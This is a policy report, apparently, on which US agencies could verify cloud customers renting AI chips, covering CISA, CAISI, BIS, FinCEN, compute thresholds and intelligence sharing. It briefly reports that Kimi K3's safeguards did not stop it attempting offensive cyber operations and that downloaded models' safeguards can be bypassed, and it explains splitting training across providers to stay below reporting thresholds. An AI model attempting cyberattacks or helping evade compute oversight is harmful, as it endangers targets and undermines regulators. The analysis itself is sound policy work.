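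CISA still offers chemical companies voluntary help through its ChemLock programme, but has cut most of its on-site assessments. The agency's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. GAO recommended offering companies a voluntary way to check names against the watchlist, but Homeland Security rejected the idea. A cloud verification law with an expiry date could also lapse, leaving providers free to stop verifying customers and CISA unable to replace the information it had received from them.

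### Did inspections make companies less open?

Companies' trust in CISA may depend more on knowing its inspectors than on whether it can fine them, particularly if it almost never does. GAO interviewed six chemical companies and three industry associations, which said that long relationships with CISA staff had let them discuss weaknesses "without fear of being sanctioned". This could be read as a reason to keep CISA away from enforcement, but many of those relationships probably date from the years when CISA could sanction the companies. The companies became less trusting after the experienced staff left, and by then CISA had already lost its power to fine them.

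The sample is small, and GAO warns that it doesn't represent the whole industry, but other evidence gives some support to the same conclusion. When Homeland Security offered lower-risk sites a faster way to get their plans approved, only 18 of 3,152 eligible sites had used it by June 2018. Officials thought one possible reason was that the fast route skipped an inspection that sites found useful. The Congressional Research Service also notes that offshore oil and gas companies, which have binding security rules, cooperate more on voluntary projects than some less regulated parts of the industry. The rules may give these companies a reason to talk to the government, or they may worry more about security.

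None of this tells us what would happen under a regulator that fined companies often. CISA has never been one.

### The 2022 incident-reporting law

Congress took a middle course in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once CISA issues a final rule, covered companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. These include most companies in those sectors that exceed the federal size limit for a small business, and some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would almost certainly cover the big cloud providers.

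If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it first asks for the information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, and if the company ignores that, CISA can ask the Justice Department to sue. The act generally prevents the government from using a company's own report to penalise it, but a company that waits for a subpoena loses that protection. Because CISA can't impose fines or sue on its own, the head of a compliance firm seems to have overstated its power in telling Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) that the law would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority".

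Under the law, CISA wouldn't know who rents which server. If someone uses a rented machine in Virginia to attack a hospital, the hospital has to report the attack, but the provider may have no incident of its own to report. The hospital's report could lead CISA to the provider, which would still have to look up the customer.

CISA has been slow to finish its cyber incident reporting rule. It published a proposal in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes complaints that the proposal covered too many companies and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. CISA planned public meetings to discuss the complaints but had to postpone the meetings when Homeland Security's funding lapsed, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to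 Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Until then, the act doesn't require companies to report anything. CISA took more than four years even though it had a clear order from Congress with a deadline, which Commerce did not have for its cloud rule.

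### How pipelines went from advice to orders

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is also part of Homeland Security, moved much faster after a crisis. For about a decade it had given pipeline companies voluntary security guidelines. Since 2020 it had also been trying to arrange a voluntary review of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Colonial's chief executive later told Congress that the pandemic and an office move had delayed the review. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led the company to shut its pipeline for several days, and drivers across the Southeast queued for petrol.

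TSA issued its first binding directive within three weeks. Operators of critical pipelines had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, look for gaps in their defences and report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, later extended to 24. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. TSA could act this quickly because its statute lets it issue urgent security directives without first asking for public comment, a power CISA does not have over private companies.

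The speed caused problems. Operators complained that parts of the second directive suited office computers better than the machines that control pipelines. In 2022 TSA rewrote it with their help, so that companies could propose their own ways of meeting its goals, subject to TSA's approval. Binding orders evidently didn't end cooperation, though these operators had little choice but to keep talking to TSA.

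The directives also divided the work in a way that a cloud scheme could copy. TSA issues the orders and can penalise companies that disobey, while CISA receives the incident reports and gives technical advice. An operator can ask CISA for help without going to the agency that could fine it, although it has to assume that the two agencies share information.

### A smaller agency without a confirmed director

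CISA would start any new work with a depleted staff. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). In November 2026 the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected to add over 400 more in the coming months. But MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* (2026) reports that the administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut $385 million and about 867 positions. Those cuts seem hard to reconcile with the planned hiring.

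CISA's chemical inspectors may be its hardest staff to replace. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025) describes a plan to phase out the inspectors and other field staff, who accounted for 224 positions and $40 million.

CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA* (2026) reports that the president's first nominee withdrew in April 2026 after waiting more than a year, and that two acting heads have run the agency since May 2025. The new nominee, Michael LoSapio, is security chief at the software company Palantir. At his Senate hearing on 19 November he wouldn't commit to asking for more money or staff.

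### What CISA could do for cloud customers

CISA is better suited to receiving reports than to the other four jobs in a verification scheme, provided the reports are about hacking. It can compare attacks across companies and warn other targets the same day. It could also check individuals' names against a government list, as it did for chemical plants. To check corporate ownership, it would need help from agencies that track foreign companies.

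CISA would be a poor choice to set computing thresholds. Its engineers know how attackers break into networks, but that knowledge is little help in working out how many H100s it takes to train a dangerous model. CISA could write rules for identity checks meant to catch hackers, but its record suggests that this would take years, and it would need a new statute to make the rules binding. It knows how to run inspections, but it has lost much of the staff who did them.

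CISA might lose the cooperation it depends on if it took on enforcement, though it is also plausible that it would not. The reason to expect a loss is that providers now volunteer information about attacks on their own systems, often before they know who was at fault. If CISA could also fine them for accepting the attacker as a customer, their lawyers would want to read every message first, and even a delay of a few hours could give the intruder time to finish the attack.

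Regulatory power might not stop companies from cooperating with CISA. Chemical companies spoke openly to an agency that could close their plants, and pipeline operators kept working with TSA after it began giving them orders. Congress could also copy the protection in the 2022 law, so that a provider's prompt report about a customer couldn't be used as evidence against the provider.

The second answer is more convincing if the regulator is as gentle as CISA was with chemical plants. But a regulator that gentle probably wouldn't persuade a provider to give up a $4 million order. If the scheme needs real penalties, it would be safer to let another agency impose them and have CISA receive the hacking reports. Homeland Security divided the roles this way for pipelines.

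## CAISI's technical expertise and its lack of enforcement power

CAISI employs the kind of engineers a verification scheme would need to assess what a customer could do with a thousand AI chips. But it can't require cloud providers, or anyone else, to give it information.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, a few days after the president's executive order on AI. Congress took an early interest in how the institute would spend its money. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) describes a letter to NIST from members of both parties, including Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has since drafted a bill to make the institute permanent.

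In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, saying that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI would focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats, and work with BIS, among others.

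Testing continued under the new name, and much of what CAISI has published since is about Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, also a Chinese model, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

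CAISI has a small budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer nonetheless reported that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

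CAISI has had trouble keeping directors. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has been filling in since.

### What happens to CAISI's advice

CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official description of the centre lists voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations. It doesn't mention any power to demand records, inspect a data centre or fine a company. Other agencies don't have to follow CAISI's advice, and President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security gave NIST only a consultative role.

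A 2026 dispute over two Anthropic models showed that this advice can have little influence. The administration made Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's tests had little effect on it.

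Five Democratic senators later called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and wanted Congress to write a process into law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. If a cloud scheme gave CAISI no formal role in decisions about customers, its engineers could expect similar treatment.

### What an engineer would do with an order for 1,000 chips

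Much of customer verification, such as checking a passport, a company registration or an ownership chart, takes the same skills whether the customer is renting chips or opening a bank account. AI expertise is useful for deciding whether an order is large enough to worry about and whether the customer's explanation for it makes sense.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data, so assume that the customer gets 40 percent of that speed:

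1,000 × 5,184,000 × 0.40 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

This is about 2 percent of the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's 2023 order. The customer would need about 49,000 chips to reach that threshold in 60 days.

The multiplication is simple, but an official could easily use the wrong numbers. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia advertises a further doubling for programs that let the chip skip half of the numbers. An official who took the highest speed on Nvidia's data sheet and assumed that the chips were always busy would get 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times the realistic figure. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took roughly that many, so the official might conclude that a mid-sized customer had trained a comparable model.

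CAISI could prevent most of these mistakes by publishing a standard method that specifies which speed to use and how a provider should measure utilisation. A provider's billing software could then do the calculation. This part of the job would therefore need good engineers only occasionally, when new chips or training methods make the method misleading.

Interpreting the result takes more judgement. The customer might have used 2 × 10^24 operations to train one model, run a hundred small experiments or answer questions from the public. Someone who has trained large models could judge whether the customer's stated purpose plausibly fits the pattern of use. For instance, a company that claims to be fine-tuning a small customer-service model has no obvious need for 1,000 chips running in sync for two months.

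### Staying below the threshold

A developer that needs 10^26 operations could split the work between five providers. Each would handle about 2 × 10^25, and none would have anything to report. Training one model across rival clouds is still awkward, but researchers are making it easier. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that separate groups of chips could train a language model together while communicating about 500 times less than usual. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so this doesn't prove that the method would work for a frontier run.

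Splitting the work over time is simpler. A developer can save a partly trained model, copy it to another provider and continue from the same point, without a fast connection between the two providers. The main obstacle is that providers usually want long contracts for very large clusters, which would be much less of a problem for a customer with 1,000 chips.

Adding up the providers' reports could expose a training run split among them, but it wouldn't help detect fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model a little further. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (the numbers adjusted during training) per token of text (a word or part of one). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20, or one 15,000th as many, which a single server with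 eight H100s could do in a little over two days.

Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and CAISI found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. NIST (2026) warned that people who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. A customer could do the same on a rented server, and the resulting model may be more dangerous than one they could have trained from scratch.

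Biden's order also would not have counted the computation used to run a model, because its threshold covered only training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the customer with 1,000 chips could get up to 10 trillion tokens from a 100-billion-parameter model in 60 days, equivalent to about 100 million novels. In practice it would get fewer, because running a model tends to use chips less efficiently than training one, but that could still be enough for a popular chatbot or a very large number of automated hacking attempts.

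BIS's threshold for data centres abroad handles this better because it measures the capacity a customer can use, regardless of what the customer does with it, but it still misses a customer using a single server. For customers that small, CAISI's evaluations may be more useful than any calculation, because the government can use them to identify which downloadable models deserve attention and how they might be misused.

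### Air crashes: the NTSB and the FAA

The United States already separates the technical body from the enforcer in aviation safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and penalises airlines that break them. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely.

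The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, though it can't order an airline to change anything. It publishes its recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. By the NTSB's own count, the organisations it advises have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. CAISI can't issue subpoenas, and no one is required to reply to its recommendations.

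The arrangement fails when the FAA thinks a recommendation costs too much. After a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet in 1988, the NTSB asked for smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in holds of that type. The FAA decided the benefits didn't justify the expense. In May 1996, a fire in the same kind of hold on ValuJet Flight 592 killed all 110 people on board. The FAA then required the equipment.

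Oversight can also fail because nobody studies the reports in time. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found in existing records more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come close there. The FAA had access to these records but hadn't acted on the pattern. A cloud regulator that collects reports but consults engineers only after something has gone wrong would make the same mistake.

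### Certificates for encryption products

NIST gets companies to meet its encryption standard without needing to fine them. Private laboratories accredited by NIST test the companies' products, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and certify the products that meet the standard. Federal law bars agencies from relying on uncertified encryption to protect sensitive information, so a company without a certificate loses access to a very large customer, the federal government.

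This works because the question has a fairly clear answer and other agencies have to accept it. But the process is slow. Companies have often waited more than a year for a certificate, and changing a certified product can require another review. An agency may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and an uncertified version that fixes it.

CAISI could certify the tools that providers use to count computing power, and BIS could accept reports only from certified tools. Certification suits these tools because their accuracy can be tested and will not change from one month to the next. It would be a mistake to certify customers the same way, because their plans can change within hours and cannot be tested in a laboratory.

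CAISI has made a small start on working this way with a federal buyer. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them.

### Pairing CAISI with BIS or FinCEN

If CAISI supplied the engineering for a cloud scheme and another agency did the enforcing, the work could be divided as follows.

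| | CAISI with BIS | CAISI with FinCEN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the threshold? | CAISI proposes it and BIS puts it in a rule | CAISI proposes it and the Treasury puts it in a rule, probably after Congress has changed the Bank Secrecy Act |
| Who interprets a report? | BIS looks at ownership and CAISI at the computing power | FinCEN looks at payments and related reports, and CAISI at the computing power |
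| Who decides? | BIS, which can require a licence if export law covers the case | FinCEN can penalise the provider, but another agency has to act against the customer |
| How does a disagreement end? | The Commerce Secretary settles it | The two departments agree, or the White House settles it |

BIS is a more natural partner for CAISI than FinCEN. It belongs to the same department, already has a metric for computing power and can take action against a foreign customer. FinCEN is better at handling large numbers of reports, but it knows less about chips and would depend on CAISI for almost every technical judgement. It would also have to give CAISI's staff access to its database.

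Suppose BIS learns that a group in Shenzhen owns the company renting the 1,000 chips, and CAISI reports that the order is far too small to train a leading model but large enough to fine-tune one many times over. BIS might still refuse the customer because of its owner, and CAISI should have no veto over that decision, since it has no special knowledge of Chinese companies. The decision is harder if BIS sees no problem with the owner but CAISI thinks the work itself is dangerous. If BIS has a long queue of other cases, it will be tempted to let the order through.

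Following the aviation model, BIS could be required to answer CAISI's advice in writing, with reasons, and CAISI could appeal a refusal to the Commerce Secretary. A 90-day deadline would work for disputes about thresholds, but individual cases would need a deadline of a few days because a customer may rent compute for only 60 days. If CAISI missed its own deadline, BIS would proceed without its advice, which would prevent a backlog like the one for encryption certificates. CAISI could publish its advice on thresholds, as the NTSB does with its recommendations, but would have to keep its advice about named customers confidential.

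Written advice wouldn't stop a Commerce Secretary from overruling the engineers to help trade talks, but it would leave a record that Congress and inspectors general could find.

### Would enforcement damage NIST's neutrality?

NIST writes standards with the companies that will use them. Those companies voluntarily send engineers to its meetings and give CAISI unreleased models. They might become more guarded if CAISI could fine them, a concern that also applies to CISA. CAISI's measurement staff would also have to prepare cases that could survive in court, and its annual budget of about $15 million couldn't pay for many of them.

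The worry that issuing fines would hurt NIST's reputation is reasonable, but NIST's experience suggests that its reputation can also suffer when people suspect another agency of using it for its own purposes. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden raised suspicions that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had published as part of a standard. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it.

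CAISI now faces similar suspicion about White House interference. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with Commerce. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the arrangement could bring CAISI more money and influence, and critics fear the White House will soften CAISI's findings. Keeping CAISI out of enforcement would not help settle that argument.

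People who want CAISI to have enforcement powers argue that agencies and companies ignore advice they don't have to follow. The Anthropic dispute supports this argument, but Britain's institute is a counterexample. It has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer reports that it has more influence within its own government than CAISI has in the US, works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency and has a technology chief who also advises the prime minister. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

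CAISI could become much more influential without the power to issue fines, but it would need more money, a guaranteed place in the decision, and a legal right to technical information from cloud providers. Providers have little reason to volunteer facts that could lose them customers. The NTSB has relied on both subpoenas and cooperation for decades, helped by a law that keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Congress could give CAISI a similar right to information and leave the penalties to BIS.

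### Bills that would put CAISI in law

CAISI has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could rename it again, shrink it or close it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is the most ambitious attempt to change that. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the draft as a 269-page framework and reports that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

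The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and let it charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces part of the text to an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, under which the commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director.

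CAISI would still write voluntary standards and would also license private auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor to check it. They would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence, and auditors could refer developers' violations to the attorneys general.

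This would separate much of the technical work from enforcement in court. A cloud scheme could use the same structure, with licensed auditors checking how providers count computing power and identify customers. But the sponsors' summary includes no duties for cloud providers, so CAISI would learn more about a handful of large developers under the bill but nothing about who rents chips from cloud providers.

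The draft also ran into trouble over a provision that would, for three years, override state laws on AI model development. Transformer reported in July that this provision had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, and that the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. By then, a committee had marked up a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed.

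That bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or Defense instead, because Commerce's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with CAISI's work on safety. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with national security work. Moving CAISI there would take it out of the commerce secretary's control, but the White House would then have to settle its disagreements with BIS.

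## Access to classified intelligence

CAISI's engineers can estimate what a customer could do with 1,000 chips, but they can't tell who the customer is working for. A cloud provider often can't either, because a front company may be a real business with genuine documents.

Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. According to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025), the Justice Department accused them of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China and seized $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. A supplier that asked for the company's registration, address and owner could have received true answers. But the supplier also needed to know where the chips would end up, which no company register records.

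A cloud customer can give someone in Shenzhen access just by sharing a login, which is easier to hide than smuggling because nothing has to be shipped. If that person connects through a server in Texas, the provider sees an American company using its account from an American address.

Intelligence agencies have other ways to find out. They might intercept a message in which the customer's director takes instructions from Shenzhen, or an informant might tell them who will use the finished model.

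### What intelligence added in the Megaspeed case

Much of what made Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, look suspicious was available without spying. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to a Singapore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Commercial trade records show that Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of AI equipment in under two years. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* reports that a Commerce official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in late 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes.

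American officials concluded from intelligence that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. Barnes, Mickle and colleagues report in *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* that a memo citing this intelligence circulated among senior policymakers in spring 2026. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and China calls the claims groundless. The government has announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but no charges, and the company denies breaking export law.

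The intelligence seems to have had little effect on policy. Swan and colleagues report that President Trump heard about it roughly a year before their article and chose not to act, partly because he didn't want to disrupt Nvidia's sales or relations with China. Better access to intelligence would not have helped Commerce much if the president already knew and didn't want to act.

But Megaspeed was unusually conspicuous, because an obscure company that spends billions of dollars on chips will eventually attract journalists and inspectors. A Delaware company that rents 1,000 chips for three months might pay about $4 million and leave no trade records, so an intercepted message could be the only clue to who is behind it.

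BIS would also need staff to follow up on leads. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The president's budget request would raise BIS's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement positions.

### Which candidates can search the files

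The American intelligence community has eighteen members, including the CIA, the NSA and smaller offices inside other departments. Treasury and Homeland Security have such offices, but Commerce does not.

FinCEN and CISA aren't members of the intelligence community, but each is in a department with an office that is. FinCEN reports to the same under secretary as Treasury's intelligence office. If FinCEN wanted to know more about a customer's parent company, it could ask that office, whose staff work with classified reports every day.

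BIS has staff with security clearances, but it relies on other departments to send it reports and answer its questions. This can work well when the White House cares about a case. But a routine question about a tenant in a Virginia data centre would have to compete with questions about terrorism and wars for an analyst's time, and BIS couldn't insist on an answer.

BIS could join the intelligence community without an act of Congress. The law that lists the members allows the president to designate others, and the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary could jointly designate BIS. Membership would give BIS more influence over what the agencies collect. However, companies consult BIS about their licences, and foreign companies might be less willing to talk to it if part of it belonged to the intelligence community.

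A less drastic option is to make the existing members share more information. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would establish the NSA's AI Security Center in law and strengthen government-wide sharing of information about AI threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

Of the existing agencies, CAISI is in the weakest position to get classified intelligence, since NIST describes CAISI's evaluations as unclassified and its department has no intelligence office. A new regulator would have to build its links to intelligence agencies from scratch. An interagency committee could bring in intelligence officials, as the government does when it assesses threats from foreign investments.

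### How a warning reaches a provider

Suppose the NSA intercepts a call showing that the Delaware company takes orders from a group in Shenzhen. The provider needs to know enough to refuse the customer, but the NSA wants to keep listening, and the group will change phones if it learns about the intercept.

The government could put the customer on a public list. This protects the source fairly well because the notice can be vague about the evidence, but the customer learns of its listing when everyone else does and can start again under another name. Listing can also take a very long time. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after it began investigating the company. The United States has also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to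 Nvidia scandal* (2026). Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June to speed up decisions about the list (Ripon Advance, *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List*, 2026).

Commerce's list would also be the wrong one for chips in the United States, because it covers only exports. An American provider could still rent computing power on those chips to a listed company, unless the company was also on the Treasury's blocked list.

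A letter to one company is much faster, since BIS can send one within days of deciding to act, and BIS needn't explain how it knows about a customer. But the letter may not stay private. When BIS wrote to Nvidia in August 2022 about chips for China, Nvidia told its investors five days later because the restriction could affect its revenue. A letter about one cloud customer would rarely matter that much to Amazon's shareholders, though it might matter to a small provider's shareholders.

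An official request can also warn the company that receives it. Commerce asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later, according to the government's account in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the government didn't explain why. The timing suggests that the request made Nvidia nervous.

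Giving companies hints works less well than giving them instructions. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing. Nvidia replied that Commerce had given it permission. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes Commerce as focusing more on enforcement and engaging less with industry, so companies may also get fewer hints in future.

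The NSA could also write a declassified summary that leaves out how it got the information. It can do this within hours for some hacking warnings, because an internet address used in an attack reveals little about who spotted it. Facts about ownership are riskier to release. If only four people know that the Shenzhen group controls the Delaware company, and a summary mentions this, the group will know to look for a leak among those four. The NSA might argue for weeks over the wording or refuse to release anything.

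Finally, an official could brief a provider's employee who has a security clearance. The largest cloud providers have many cleared employees because they run classified systems for the government. The briefing could happen the same day and include more detail, but a small provider might wait months for its first clearance. The employee also couldn't explain to colleagues why the company should turn down a $4 million order, and the risk of a leak would grow with each person the employee had to persuade.

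Officials may not trust the person they most need to warn. Intelligence agencies sometimes give "defensive briefings" to Americans whom foreign spies are targeting. Swan and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive didn't get one, though they couldn't establish why. One possible reason is that a briefing might have alerted Ms. Huang to the surveillance, which was still going on when they published. Companies that had been affiliated with her were still buying Nvidia chips that year.

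The best way to deal with most front companies would be to send the provider a private letter ordering it to refuse the customer, without giving reasons. This works only if the sender has the legal power to give that order. The NSA lacks that power over ordinary commercial rentals, and BIS has it only where export law applies.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has already decided who should handle some classified information about AI. The president's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order only required the three agencies to consult NIST, even though NIST's CAISI already tested AI models.

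There is a sensible reason to give the NSA this job. A realistic hacking test may use flaws and methods that the government wants to keep secret, and the NSA knows more of these than CAISI does. But CAISI's engineers would be just as useful with clearances, and the order shows how an administration can sideline technical expertise by treating it as an alternative to intelligence access.

The same three agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

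The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing AI models. This stops agencies from using the order as authority for such a requirement, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The provision also doesn't mention renting chips, so it wouldn't prevent Commerce from finishing its cloud rule.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish both the tests and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is unclear how much they delivered by then, and outsiders would struggle to judge a classified test. The order also asked Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, but Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for 2027 funding for it.

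None of this covers cloud customers. The selection of trusted partners comes closest, since the government helps decide who gets access, but that access is to a powerful model rather than a cluster of chips. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions for hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud involving AI. That could help catch an intruder who rents a server with a false passport, but only after someone has noticed the crime.

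Three days later, the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about getting advanced AI to the military and intelligence agencies. It also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this help could include sharing information and giving technical support. An NSA officer could therefore warn a provider about a dangerous customer, but the memorandum is meant to secure data centres, not to identify their customers.

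### Two task forces

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The other members he named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of them comes from Commerce, Treasury or Homeland Security, the departments with all the existing agencies that might run a cloud scheme.

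The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the force will examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. The report could cover customer verification, but the announced tasks don't require it.

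Clayton's appointment makes an intelligence-led scheme more plausible than it was a year ago. US intelligence agencies had wanted a greater role in evaluating advanced AI models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The country's intelligence chief now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

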